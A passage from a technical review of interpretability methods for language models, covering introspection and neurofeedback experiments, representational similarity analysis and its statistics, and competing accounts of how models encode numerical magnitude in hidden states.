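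Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest that models can notice a disturbance without knowing its content. Qwen guessed "apple" in 74.8% of its 4,733 wrong guesses. When they had the model say the injected word before the question, correct naming improved more than detection did at every layer. They compare the models to people who notice something unusual in their thinking and then make up a plausible explanation.

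*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections accurately but questions whether detection involves self-knowledge. A smoke alarm responds reliably to smoke without representing anything about itself, and a model might similarly react to an irregularity in its hidden states and report it. Such a model could have as high a d′ as one that represents its own states, because d′ measures only how well the answers separate trials with an injection from trials without one. Researchers need other evidence to find out how the model detects injections.

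Training a model to detect injections does not settle this either. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that such training may install a new mechanism rather than reveal an existing ability. Ferrara trained Qwen2.5-7B to report one type of intervention, and it then answered correctly on all 100 trials with a new random vector and all 100 trials without one. The reported d′ of 5.15 matches the highest value that a standard correction for perfect scores allows with 100 trials of each kind. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Rivera (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that could name injected concepts it had not seen in training.

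Untrained models can also have information that their answers leave out. In Ferrara's experiments, a linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B detected the intervention with 95.8% accuracy, although the model always said that nothing had changed. Its stated confidence in this answer averaged 0.62 with an intervention and 0.86 without. Confidence separated the two kinds of trial with an ROC area of 0.647. But the intervention might lower the model's confidence in any answer, so this result also needs a control with unrelated questions.

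### Neurofeedback

Neurofeedback experiments use the hidden states that ordinary text produces, whereas an injected vector creates a state that a model never encounters in normal use. The method comes from neuroscience, where people watch a live display of their own brain activity and learn to regulate it.

Ji-An and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, ran sentences through a model, projected the hidden states for each one onto a chosen direction, and converted the result into a label of 0 or 1. They then gave the model a series of labelled sentences and had it either predict the label of a new sentence or shift its own hidden states toward one of the labels. One direction came from a classifier that separated moral from immoral behaviour. Others were principal components, which are the directions along which the hidden states vary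 most and may have no obvious meaning.

A model may be able to predict the labels from the text alone. If the label matches the morality of the sentence in 90% of cases, a reader who judges morality perfectly will score 90% without access to the hidden states. A model must score higher than that reader to show that it uses its own hidden states. Lindsey makes a similar objection and extends it to control: a model that intends to write about a topic will represent the topic more strongly, whether or not it can control its hidden states directly.

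*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations by changing the hidden states directly. If the model relied only on patterns in the examples, its reports should stay the same when the states changed. In the Gemma and Llama models tested, the reports often changed to match, which the paper calls preliminary evidence of monitoring. This evidence faces the same objection as concept injection, since an added vector can push the model toward one label without any monitoring.

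To test whether models can control their hidden states, Lindsey had Claude models copy out a sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He measured how closely the hidden states during copying matched the vector for that word. In every model, the match was closer when he instructed the model to think about the word than when he instructed it not to. The models wrote nothing about aquariums, but the prompt contained the word, so some of its representation could have carried over.

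*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) used a stricter test. It kept the visible text constant and didn't tell the model how the experimenters scored its hidden states, so the model could not succeed by choosing different words or following a named topic. Across four open models and three datasets, significant control effects appeared in only some settings.

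## Representational similarity analysis of hidden states

Unlike experiments with injected vectors, representational similarity analysis (RSA) doesn't need the model's answers, only its hidden states. The distances between the hidden states for every pair of stimuli form a table called a dissimilarity matrix, and the distances that a theory predicts form another. Neuroscientists use RSA because they can compare the two matrices, which have the same rows and columns, without matching single neurons to parts of the theory. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) sets out the standard steps for brain data, and these steps carry over to language models with few changes.

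### From sentences to a rank correlation

The experimenter puts each stimulus into the same set of carrier sentences. In his study of Weber's law, Cacioli used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 and five carriers, such as "The number 20 is a quantity". He recorded the hidden state of each number at every layer and averaged it over the five sentences to reduce the influence of the wording. Because the model processes text from left to right, two carriers that differ only after the number produce the same hidden state for it.

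The next step is to compute a distance for each pair of averaged hidden states u and v. The two usual choices are the Euclidean distance |u − v| and the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the vectors:

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Each theory then supplies a matrix of predicted distances, called a template. If a model spaces numbers evenly, the distance between a and b should grow with |a − b|. If it spaces them logarithmically, the distance should grow with |ln a − ln b|. Four numbers are enough to show the difference. The measured distances in this table are invented:

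| Pair | Linear template | Logarithmic template | Digit-count template | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 2 and 10 | 8 | 1.61 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 and 20 | 18 | 2.30 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 1 and 10 | 9 | 2.30 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 20 | 19 | 3.00 | 1 | 0.36 |

The linear template puts 10 and 20 farther apart than 2 and 10. The logarithmic template does the reverse, because 20 is twice 10 while 10 is five times 2.

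Finally, the experimenter ranks the distances in each column and correlates the ranks (Spearman's correlation). Ranks are safer than raw values because a theory usually predicts which pairs should lie farther apart but not by how much. In the example, the correlation with the measured distances is 0.97 for the logarithmic template and 0.71 for the linear one. The linear template's correlation is quite high even though it gets the critical comparison wrong, because both templates put 1 and 2 close together and 1 and 20 farthest apart. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence for a template until the experimenter has tried the competing ones.

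The digit-count template predicts only whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Templates like this are used to test for a category boundary. They contain many ties, and Spearman's correlation scores them too highly as a result. In a simulation by Nili and colleagues, two templates with ties significantly outperformed the one that had generated the data. They recommend Kendall's τ_A instead, which is the number of pairs of distances the template orders correctly minus the number it orders wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs. Tied pairs therefore add nothing to the numerator. In the table, Spearman's correlation ranks the digit-count template (0.83) above the linear one (0.71), while τ_A ranks it below (0.53 against 0.60). Both measures rank the logarithmic template first.

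### Significance when the distances are not independent

Twenty-six numbers give 26 × 25 / 2 = 325 distances, but far fewer than 325 independent observations. Each number belongs to 25 pairs, so if the hidden state for 700 is unusual, 25 distances change together. In the extreme case, every distance is the sum of two amounts, one for each number. The correlation over the 325 pairs then equals the correlation over the 26 amounts, and its standard deviation under chance is 0.20, compared with 0.056 for 325 independent distances. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore only 1.5 standard deviations from zero in the extreme case, although it would be more than five if the distances were independent.

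The Mantel test solves this problem by shuffling the stimuli instead of the distances. The experimenter reassigns the labels in one matrix, so that the row and column for 2 might become those for 500, and correlates the relabeled matrix with the other one. Each shuffled matrix keeps the dependence between its distances but has the wrong labels. Cacioli did this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a correlation at least as high as the real one.

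The test needs enough stimuli to produce a small p-value. The four numbers in the example have only 24 possible orders, and swapping 1 with 20 and 2 with 10 leaves the logarithmic template unchanged, so the p-value could never fall below 2/24, or 0.083. Nili and colleagues put the minimum at seven stimuli, and their software requires twenty.

A significant Mantel test shows that two matrices are related, but not that one template fits better than another, because shuffling the labels destroys the fit of both. With a longer list of numbers, the linear template would probably pass the test too, even if the true spacing were logarithmic. Comparing the templates requires estimating how large a difference between them could arise if both fitted equally well. Cacioli counted a layer as a success if the logarithmic template passed the Mantel test, had the higher correlation, and had the lower AIC,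 a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters. The last two conditions compare the templates, but they don't indicate how easily a different list of numbers could reverse their order. The standard AIC formula also treats all 325 distances as independent.

Bootstrapping over stimuli fills this gap. The experimenter draws 26 numbers with replacement from the original 26, computes both correlations, records the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. If the logarithmic template has the higher correlation in nearly every draw, its lead does not depend on a few particular numbers. An average draw contains about 17 different numbers, some more than once. A number has a distance of zero from its own copy in every matrix, which would create artificial agreement, so *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) leaves such pairs out.

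The bootstrap supports conclusions about new stimuli of the same kind if the stimuli tested resemble a random sample. A hand-picked list of mostly round numbers, for example, is a poor sample of numbers in general. Nili and colleagues also warn that the basic bootstrap is slightly optimistic.

Generalising to other language models requires a sample of models, just as generalising to other people requires a sample of people. In theory, one could resample models and stimuli together. Schütt and colleagues found that the simple way of doing this counts measurement noise three times, and they derived a correction. But Cacioli preregistered only two models for his main tests, which is too few to resample usefully.

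Testing more layers can't replace testing more models, because neighbouring layers share most of their content and a peculiarity of the stimuli will show up in all of them. Cacioli reports that 16 of 16 layers in each of the two models favoured logarithmic spacing for numbers, durations and distances, which makes 96 successes. If the layers' results correlate at 0.9, the formula given earlier for repeated items makes 16 layers equivalent to about 1.1 independent observations. The 96 successes would then be closer to six independent observations, drawn from two models.

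### Comparing a model's choices with its hidden states

Both matrices can also come from measurements, as when Schiekiera and colleagues (ICML 2026) compared word choices with hidden states. They used 5,000 common English nouns and eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi, Qwen and rnj families.

In the forced-choice task, the model saw a cue word and 16 candidates and picked the two most closely related to the cue. Each cue had 313 trials, which together covered all the other nouns once, for a total of 12.5 million trials across cues and models. In the free-association task, the model produced five words for each cue, repeated 126 times, for another 5 million trials. Both tasks yielded about 630 associations per cue. The researchers counted how often each response followed each cue, gave less weight to responses that were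 common across cues, and treated two cues as similar if they led to similar responses. They shuffled the candidates but did not counterbalance their order, so any preference for certain positions in the list probably added noise to the forced choices.

They recorded the hidden states in four contexts: averaged over 50 ordinary sentences, in a question about the word's meaning, and in the instructions for each of the two tasks. They then correlated the hidden-state similarities with those from behaviour and from three other references. These are the averages over all models, layers and contexts:

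| Source of the word similarities | Correlation with the hidden states |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText (an older set of fixed word vectors) | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT (an older language model) | 0.11 |

The match with forced choice ranged from 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary sentences to 0.55 for Gemma-2-9B with the forced-choice instructions. The best-matching layers were about 30% of the way through the model when the prompt drew attention to the word, and about 72% of the way through with ordinary sentences. The layer at which hidden states best match behaviour therefore depends partly on the prompt.

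Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the weak result for free association to sparse data, since two cues rarely share many freely chosen responses. A second analysis, which measured how many of each word's nearest neighbours in the hidden states were also its nearest neighbours in behaviour, fits this explanation. For the five nearest neighbours, the overlap was 20% with forced choice and 18% with free association, compared with 0.1% by chance. As the neighbourhood grew to 200 words, the overlap rose to 29% for forced choice but fell for free association. So free association recovers a word's closest neighbours almost as well as forced choice does. The advantage of forced choice comes from weaker relationships, which rarely appear in the model's responses unless it has to choose among mostly unrelated words.

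Forced choice might match the hidden states only because both reflect general facts about English. To test this, the researchers fitted a regression to pairs among 4,000 of the words and used it to predict hidden-state similarities among the other 1,000. FastText, BERT and the other seven models together explained 56.9% of the variance. Adding the forced-choice and free-association data raised this to 58.7%, a gain of 1.8 percentage points. The reported gains are 2.2 points for forced choice alone and 0.2 for free association alone, which do not quite fit the combined gain. Some models showed much larger gains, such as 15.9 points for Gemma-2-9B with ordinary sentences.

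On average, most of what forced choice reveals about a model's hidden states is common to all eight models. Still, a classifier given a word's forced-choice similarities to 1,000 other words identified the right model 99.96% of the time, compared with 58.7% for free association and 12.5% by chance. Small but consistent differences in the choices are enough for that, and they need not correspond to differences in the hidden states. Forced choice needs only a model's text output, so researchers could use it on closed models, but they could not check whether the results match those models' hidden states.

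### A few coordinates can dominate the distances

The cosine of two vectors is the sum of uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|) over all coordinates, so a few very large coordinates can outweigh the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found this in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all small by current standards. In the last layer of XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates averaged 180. If the other 767 have a typical size of 0.77, they contribute 1.4% of the vector's squared length, and the cosine between any two words' vectors is about 0.99.

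A large coordinate that hardly changes raises all similarities by about the same amount, which has little effect on their ranks. A large coordinate that varies from word to word distorts the ranks more. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the most dominant coordinate from the last layer of XLNet, the recomputed cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the original ones. In GPT-2, the figure was 23% after they removed three coordinates. They also set single coordinates to zero and found that those dominating the cosine did not dominate the models' predictions. These coordinates mostly varied with punctuation and a word's position in the text.

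Token position can affect the results of experiments with numbers. In Mistral-7B, the last digit of "10" comes one token later than "9" would in the same sentence, so a dominant coordinate that tracked position would separate one-digit from two-digit numbers regardless of their value.

The severity of the problem depends on the model. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest values reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with such extreme values, one or two directions can account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last hidden states of different prompts and found an average cosine of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and about 0.8 in a Pythia model. The severity also depends on the token. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language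 Models* (2025) found the extreme values mainly at the start of the text and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops, so an experimenter who reads the hidden state at a number or a noun may avoid the worst of them.

A common remedy is to standardise the coordinates by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the models that Timkey and van Schijndel tested, this brought the cosines closer to human judgments of word similarity. Schiekiera and colleagues only subtracted the mean, which raised the average gain from forced choice in their regression from 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points.

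Standardising gives a coordinate that contains almost no information as much weight as an important one. Removing the dominant coordinates may also discard something the model uses, since *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that these coordinates favour frequent tokens. Whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates. With 26 numbers and 4,096 coordinates, whitening based on those same 26 hidden states normally makes all 325 pairwise distances exactly equal, which leaves no similarity structure to analyse.

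### The choice of distance

Cosine distance ignores the length of the vectors. If a model represented larger numbers by longer vectors in the same direction, all cosine distances would be zero, while Euclidean distances would show the differences. Subtracting the mean from the hidden states can also distort cosines. If the numbers lay on a straight line in order of size, every centred hidden state would point one way or the other along it, so all cosines would be 1 or −1 and a continuous scale would look like two categories. Centring leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. Cacioli computed both distances and found that they always favoured the same template, so his result probably doesn't depend on the choice of distance.

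Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, show how much the choice of distance measure can affect the result of RSA. They tested whether nine measures of word frequency or nine of emotional meaning better explained how quickly people recognise 4,026 words, where frequency is known to be the better explanation. In random samples of 50 words, RSA selected frequency 98% of the time with Euclidean distance but only 73% of the time with correlation distance, which compares the shapes of two profiles and ignores their overall level. Overall level contains most of the information here, because a common word scores high on all nine frequency measures and a rare word scores low on all of them.

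### Confounded stimuli and simple features

In the example with 1, 2, 10 and 20, the logarithmic template and the digit-count template correlate at 0.85. Hidden states that reflected only the number of digits would therefore appear to support logarithmic spacing. The best remedy is to choose stimuli for which the two templates correlate weakly. Otherwise, researchers can enter both templates into one regression. Cacioli did this and reports that log magnitude explained 55% to 63% of the variance after controlling for digit count, while digit count explained 8% to 15% after controlling for log magnitude.

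This only works for templates that differ enough. If the frequency of a number n in the training text is proportional to 1/n^α, then

|ln f(a) − ln f(b)| = α · |ln a − ln b|

and a template based on log frequency ranks the pairs exactly as the logarithmic template does. In a large sample of web text, Cacioli found that numbers up to 1,000 roughly follow such a law, with α = 0.77. No regression on the numbers alone can then separate size from frequency, except where individual numbers depart from the law, as round ones might. He therefore examined 26 nouns with similar probabilities to those of the numbers. Their distances correlated with meaning at 0.41 to 0.66 and with frequency at only 0.04 to 0.17. This makes frequency a less likely explanation for the number results, but nouns differ from each other in many more ways than numbers do, and those differences could hide an effect of frequency.

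RSA may also exaggerate the importance of simple features. A feature's contribution to the squared Euclidean distance grows with the square of how widely it spreads the hidden states, whether or not the model relies on it. If digit count spreads them three times as widely as magnitude does, it contributes nine times as much to the average squared distance. A model may well represent simple features, such as word length, more prominently than complex features it uses just as much.

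Gao and colleagues demonstrated the underlying weakness in simulations. They added up ten features to produce a response, then gave RSA a list of those features plus ten irrelevant ones. When the correlation among the irrelevant features rose from 0.2 to 0.8, so that they acted almost like a single large feature, RSA's accuracy in choosing the correct list fell from 91.6% to 76.1%. Regression, which can give irrelevant features a weight near zero, stayed at about 94%.

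### Different mechanisms with the same distances

Even without confounds, a match between two matrices does not determine how the model represents the stimuli. One model might place the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 at equal steps along a single direction. Another might use a separate coordinate for each doubling, so that 2 activates one coordinate, 4 activates two and 8 activates three. The distance between two numbers is proportional to the number of doublings between them in the first model and to the square root of that number in the second. The distances have the same ranks in both models, so both have a rank correlation of 1 with the logarithmic template. Cacioli acknowledges this limit and claims only that the distances are compressed roughly logarithmically, not that the model stores a logarithm.

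Rotating all the hidden states together also leaves the distances between them unchanged, but it would change the model's output because the later layers are trained to respond to particular directions. To find out what information the model uses, researchers have to change the hidden states and observe the effect on its answers.

### RSA or regression

Researchers can also choose between theories by regression, in which they fit weights that predict a response from the features each theory proposes. Gao and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated data, where the right answer is known. In each of 1,000 runs, both methods had to choose between the 20 features that had produced the response and a rival set in which five of them had been replaced. With 200 stimuli and correlation distance, they chose correctly at these rates:

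| Origin of the response | Regression | RSA with Pearson's correlation | RSA with Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the features | 94.2% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| Position in the geometry, linear | 97.1% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Position in the geometry, S-shaped | 95.9% | 99.0% | 99.3% |

Regression did significantly better than RSA with Spearman's correlation in the first row, and both versions of RSA did significantly better than regression in the last row. But with Euclidean distance and Pearson's correlation, RSA reached only 85.4% and 83.4% in the two geometry-based cases. The choice of distance thus made a larger difference than the choice between RSA and regression.

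Fitting weights to the features before running RSA can improve a theory's fit without making it easier to choose between theories, because a competing theory may improve as much. In simulated brain recordings, fitting weights raised the correct feature set's correlation with new data from 0.37 to 0.62, but it also raised the rival set's from 0.33 to 0.59. In noisier data, it did not make the choice between the two sets more accurate.

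Regression on hidden states usually means training a probe, which must then be tested on new items. Cacioli's probe fitted the logarithms of his 26 numbers perfectly at every layer, but it could have fitted the numbers themselves just as well. RSA with a fixed template has no weights to fit, so it can compare the two theories with 26 numbers, although which theory fits better may still depend on the distance measure and the list of numbers.

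## How the size of numbers is laid out in hidden states

Researchers have described the hidden states of numbers in five ways: as a logarithmic scale, a linear scale, a circle for each digit, a set of waves, or a blend of size and spelling. Several of the studies used the same or closely related models, so much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in method.

### Logarithmic and linear spacing

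In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) gave models a few examples such as "57=57", followed by a new number near a power of ten and an equals sign, and recorded the hidden state at that sign. They reduced the hidden states to one dimension with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which they vary most, and measured the gaps between successive powers of ten. If each gap is β times the one before it, β is 10 on a linear scale and 1 on a logarithmic scale, where all the gaps are equal.

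They repeated the analysis with partial least squares (PLS), which looks for the direction that best tracks the numbers' actual values. As a control, they used random letter strings with about as many tokens as the numbers. In the last two columns, 1 means that the PCA projections are in perfect order:

| Model | β with PCA | β with PLS | Order of numbers | Order of letter strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
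| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

With PCA, all six models are much closer to a logarithmic scale than to a linear one. With PLS, β rises in every model, as expected, because PLS looks for a direction proportional to the number itself. The letter strings have no numerical size, yet in Pythia and Mistral they line up almost as well as the numbers do, apparently by length. Part of the number line in these two models may therefore reflect how many tokens a number has.

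Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave Llama-2 and Mistral models addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits and trained linear probes to read the numbers from the hidden states. The probes predicted log₂ x, not x. "Linearly" in the title means that a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates is enough to read the value, which is compatible with logarithmic spacing. More complex probes did no better. Cacioli says his own work resolves a contradiction between the two studies, but he wrongly describes these probes as having favoured a linear target.

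The probes' predictions correlated very highly with the true values, but this is weak evidence of a precise scale. If the numbers are drawn evenly within each length, the number of digits alone explains 99% of the variance in their logarithms. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained other probes to predict a random number of the same length. These did less well, so the hidden states contain information about more than length. Still, the original probes recovered fewer than half of the numbers to within 1%. An error of 1% turns 500 into 505, which is too imprecise for arithmetic.

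### Circles, waves and spelling

When a model gets a sum wrong, the error is often in a single digit. If the right answer is 833, a typical error is 633 or 823 rather than 834. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, looked for the cause in the hidden states of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They trained a probe for each digit t to predict a point on a circle:

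(cos 2πt/10, sin 2πt/10)

On this circle, 9 is next to 0 and 5 is opposite 0. When tested on 200 numbers held out from training, the probes got every digit right for 91% in Llama and 92% in Mistral. A probe that used a single circle for the whole number was right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy in other number bases was mostly below 20%, except in base 5, where it was 67% in Llama and 72% in Mistral.

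In a code made only of such circles, distances would not reliably match numerical differences. If all the circles had the same size, 199 would be as far from 194 as from 699, because in each case one digit moves to the opposite side of its circle. Levy and Geva allow that the same hidden state may also represent the number in other ways.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025; published at ACL 2026) describes the code as a set of waves. A wave with period T gives the number n the coordinates cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T). With T = 10, this is the circle for the last digit, so the two accounts overlap. The researchers trained probes built from these waves on six models reading ordinary text. In most layers and models, the probes identified the exact value of more than 90% of numbers they had not seen in training. In Llama-3.2-1B, a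 probe trained on one layer also worked on most others, apart from the first and last.

They call the code almost perfectly universal. They used RSA to compare the models' starting vectors for numbers and found more agreement between models for these vectors than for those of 1,000 random tokens. They report that all eight models share the same 63 strongest frequencies, but they chose 63 because it was the largest number for which agreement was perfect. An earlier paper by an overlapping team, *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), found an exception in OLMo 2 32B.

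Spelling also affects how models treat numbers. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two distances. The numerical one is essentially 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger, so it depends only on their ratio. The other is the edit distance, which counts how many characters one has to change, add or delete to turn one number into the other. For 100 and 200, the numerical distance is 0.5 and the edit distance is 1. The table gives the average share of variance in the ratings that each distance explained. In two of the conditions, the prompt marked the numbers as integers or as strings of characters:

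| Prompt | Both distances | Numerical distance alone | Edit distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Marked as integers, "int()" | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Marked as strings, "str()" | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Replacing the ratio-based distance with the simple difference lowered the combined figure for plain numbers from 0.73 to 0.57. Linear probes could recover both kinds of distance from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B but could not fully separate them.

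The way a number is spelled can also lead to wrong answers. In one task, the target concentration was about 785 ppm, and the model had to choose the closer of 685 and 791. Llama-3.1-8B chose the option with more matching digits in 37% of such cases, Llama-3.1-70B in 11% and GPT-4o in 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the rates rose to 47%, 19% and 0.4%. These models are now old, and the variation among them suggests that the error is not inevitable.

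### Distances in the Weber study

In his March 2026 preprint on Weber's law, Cacioli analysed distances between hidden states instead of training a probe to read values from them. He registered his hypotheses for the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and later added Qwen2.5-7B. The stimuli included 26 numbers, 19 durations from one second to one year, and 14 distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres.

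In Llama's best-fitting layers for numbers, the hidden-state distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the logarithmic template and 0.51 to 0.69 with the linear one. In Qwen, the correlation with the logarithmic template was lower, at up to 0.79 in most layers, but still higher than with the linear one.

Cacioli also fitted a curve that includes both templates:

d = a + b · |n₁^β − n₂^β|

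Here β is an exponent, not the ratio of gaps above. At β = 1 the spacing is linear, and as β approaches 0 it becomes logarithmic. The fitted value for numbers was about 0.01 in all three models. With this exponent, the distance from 100 to 1,000 is only 1.05 times the distance from 1 to 10, while on a linear scale it would be 100 times as long. The values might be so similar and so close to zero because the fitting procedure had a lower limit. The preprint compares them with Stevens's exponents, but those come from people's ratings and not from distances between internal states, so the two shouldn't be compared.

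For durations and distances, the unit words may explain part of the apparent logarithmic spacing. Seconds, minutes, hours and days are already in order of size, so a model that arranged only the unit words would still produce hidden states whose spacing partly fits the logarithmic template. In a check, the hidden states for two equal quantities in different units were less similar than those for two unequal quantities in the same unit. The evidence for logarithmic spacing is therefore stronger for plain numbers.

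The controls for plain numbers vary in strength. Digit count has an effect, but in the earlier regression magnitude explained much more of the variance. Cacioli's check for an effect of tokenisation is weak. It kept only the numbers that are single tokens, and the variance explained changed by 0.006, but 25 of the 26 numbers are single tokens in Llama-3, so it could hardly have changed much. Stronger evidence against a tokenisation effect is that Llama's hidden states are logarithmically spaced even though nearly all the numbers have the same length in tokens. This argument doesn't extend to Mistral, which uses a separate token for each digit. Frequency remains the hardest alternative to rule out, because the matched nouns are only indirect evidence against it.

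The preprint also reports no sign of periodic codes, but it did not test for them. Cacioli had planned to look for them only if the other curves fitted badly, which never happened. His list of numbers would also have made them hard to find. From 10 upwards, every number except 15 ends in zero, so a circular code for the last digit would add nothing to the distances between those ending in zero.

### Weber fractions in the models' answers

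If a model compares numbers by their positions on a logarithmic scale, its accuracy should depend on their ratio. Cacioli tested this with the comparisons described earlier, such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight":

| Model | Correct answers | Weber fraction | 95% interval | Better predictor of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 78.5% | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.36 | ratio |
| Mistral-7B | 74.8% | 0.53 | not reported | absolute difference |
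| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.9% | 0.18 | 0.04 to 1.53 | ratio |

The registered hypothesis failed because it required Llama and Mistral to both follow Weber's law, and they did not both do so. Qwen was not part of that test. The Weber fractions for Llama and Qwen lie within the human range, which the preprint gives as 0.10 to 0.25, but their intervals are so wide that the models could be much more or much less sensitive than people.

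The shape of Llama's curve is a further reason for caution. An observer with a Weber fraction of 0.20 and normally distributed noise on a logarithmic scale would get about 57% right when one quantity is 5% larger than the other, and almost 100% when it is three times as large. Before correction for position bias, Llama scored 75%, the usual threshold, at the smallest ratio and 89% at the largest. The errors at the largest ratio can't come from quantities lying too close together on the scale. The model may have misread some of the expressions, or position bias may have overridden the evidence.

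Accuracy followed ratios even less in a task by Levy and Geva, in which Llama-3-8B compared numbers that differed in one digit. Its accuracy was 94% when the numbers differed in the units, 97% in the tens and 92% in the hundreds. A difference in the hundreds is the largest in size and ratio, so on a logarithmic scale it should have been the easiest to detect. The model may compare digits directly when numbers are written in digits, and rely on approximate size when the quantities are in words.

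### Why efficient coding predicts a logarithm

The main explanation for logarithmic spacing is efficient coding, a theory from neuroscience. Suppose a system represents a number s by a response f(s) between 0 and 1, with the same amount of noise everywhere. To carry as much information as possible, it should use every part of the range equally often. It therefore has to give more of the range to common numbers than to rare ones, which means that the slope of f must be proportional to the probability p(s):

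f′(s) ∝ p(s)

If the probability of a number s is proportional to 1/s, then f(s) is a logarithm. The intervals 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 then have equal total probability, and each takes up a third of the range of f between 1 and 1,000.

In Cacioli's count of web text, which covered about six million whole numbers in 500,000 documents, frequency instead fell roughly as 1/s^0.77. This supports the general premise that small numbers are much more common than large ones, but the simple theory turns this frequency law into

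f(s) ∝ s^0.23

which is a power law. The three groups would get 18%, 30% and 51% of the range instead of a third each. The preprint considers exponents from 0.5 to 1.5 close enough to produce approximately logarithmic spacing. Even so, the spacing it reports (an exponent of about 0.01) is more compressed than this form of the theory predicts from its own count.

The evidence is also correlational, as Cacioli acknowledges. He counted numbers in a public collection of web text and found logarithmic spacing in models trained on other large bodies of text, but he didn't change the text or the models. People use numbers with similar ratios in similar contexts, such as prices or ages, and a model could learn the spacing from these contexts even if every number were equally common. Separating the two explanations would require training models on text with altered number frequencies and checking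 whether the spacing changed.

Efficient coding also assumes limited capacity, and it is unclear what the corresponding limit is in a language model. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026) reanalyzes the same author's earlier data to measure how much each number's hidden states vary across the five carrier sentences. If this spread is proportional to n^α, then α = 1 would match many biological systems, where noise grows in proportion to magnitude. In the three models tested, the spread shrank slightly as the numbers grew, with α between −0.03 and −0.05 over all dimensions and between −0.09 and −0.21 along the direction that best separated the numbers.

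Cacioli concludes that the models share the geometry of biological systems but not their noise. However, in Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli's analysis, either a logarithmic scale or proportional noise is enough to produce Weber's law. Both together would make sensitivity fall as 1/s², too fast for the law. When Cacioli removed the average effect of each sentence, α was between −0.005 and −0.009, so the spread was nearly constant, as a logarithmic scale requires to produce Weber's law.

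The spread also had a correlation of about 0.84 with the logarithm of each number's frequency. He suggests that common numbers occur in more varied contexts. But small numbers are also more common, so this correlation can't separate the effect of frequency from that of size. Variation across five fixed sentences is also only a rough substitute for noise.

### How far the accounts can be reconciled

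A hidden state has thousands of coordinates, so it can contain approximate size and exact digits at once. Suppose one coordinate is ln n and two others place the last digit on a circle of radius 1. The numbers 20 and 500 are 3.2 apart, entirely because of the logarithm. The numbers 347 and 348 are about 0.62 apart, almost entirely because of the circle, since their logarithms differ by only 0.003. An analysis of widely spaced round numbers would find a logarithmic scale, a linear probe would recover the approximate size, and a circular probe would recover the exact last digit.

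Most of the results can hold for the same model because the methods detect different features. RSA and PCA mainly detect the features that contribute most to the distances across the whole set of numbers, while a probe can find a feature that contributes very little, provided it is consistent. Wave-based probes can therefore succeed even if waves don't determine the overall distances, and hidden states can encode digits even when their distances correlate highly with the logarithmic template.

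But the strongest versions of some accounts are incompatible. If a code consisted only of the paired waves described above, the distance between two numbers would depend only on their difference, so 1 and 2 would be as far apart as 901 and 902. On a logarithmic scale, the first distance is more than 600 times the second. Such waves alone therefore can't produce the Weber study's distances. Testing the combined account would require a list that includes many neighbouring numbers as well as round ones, and a single regression with templates for size, digits and spelling.

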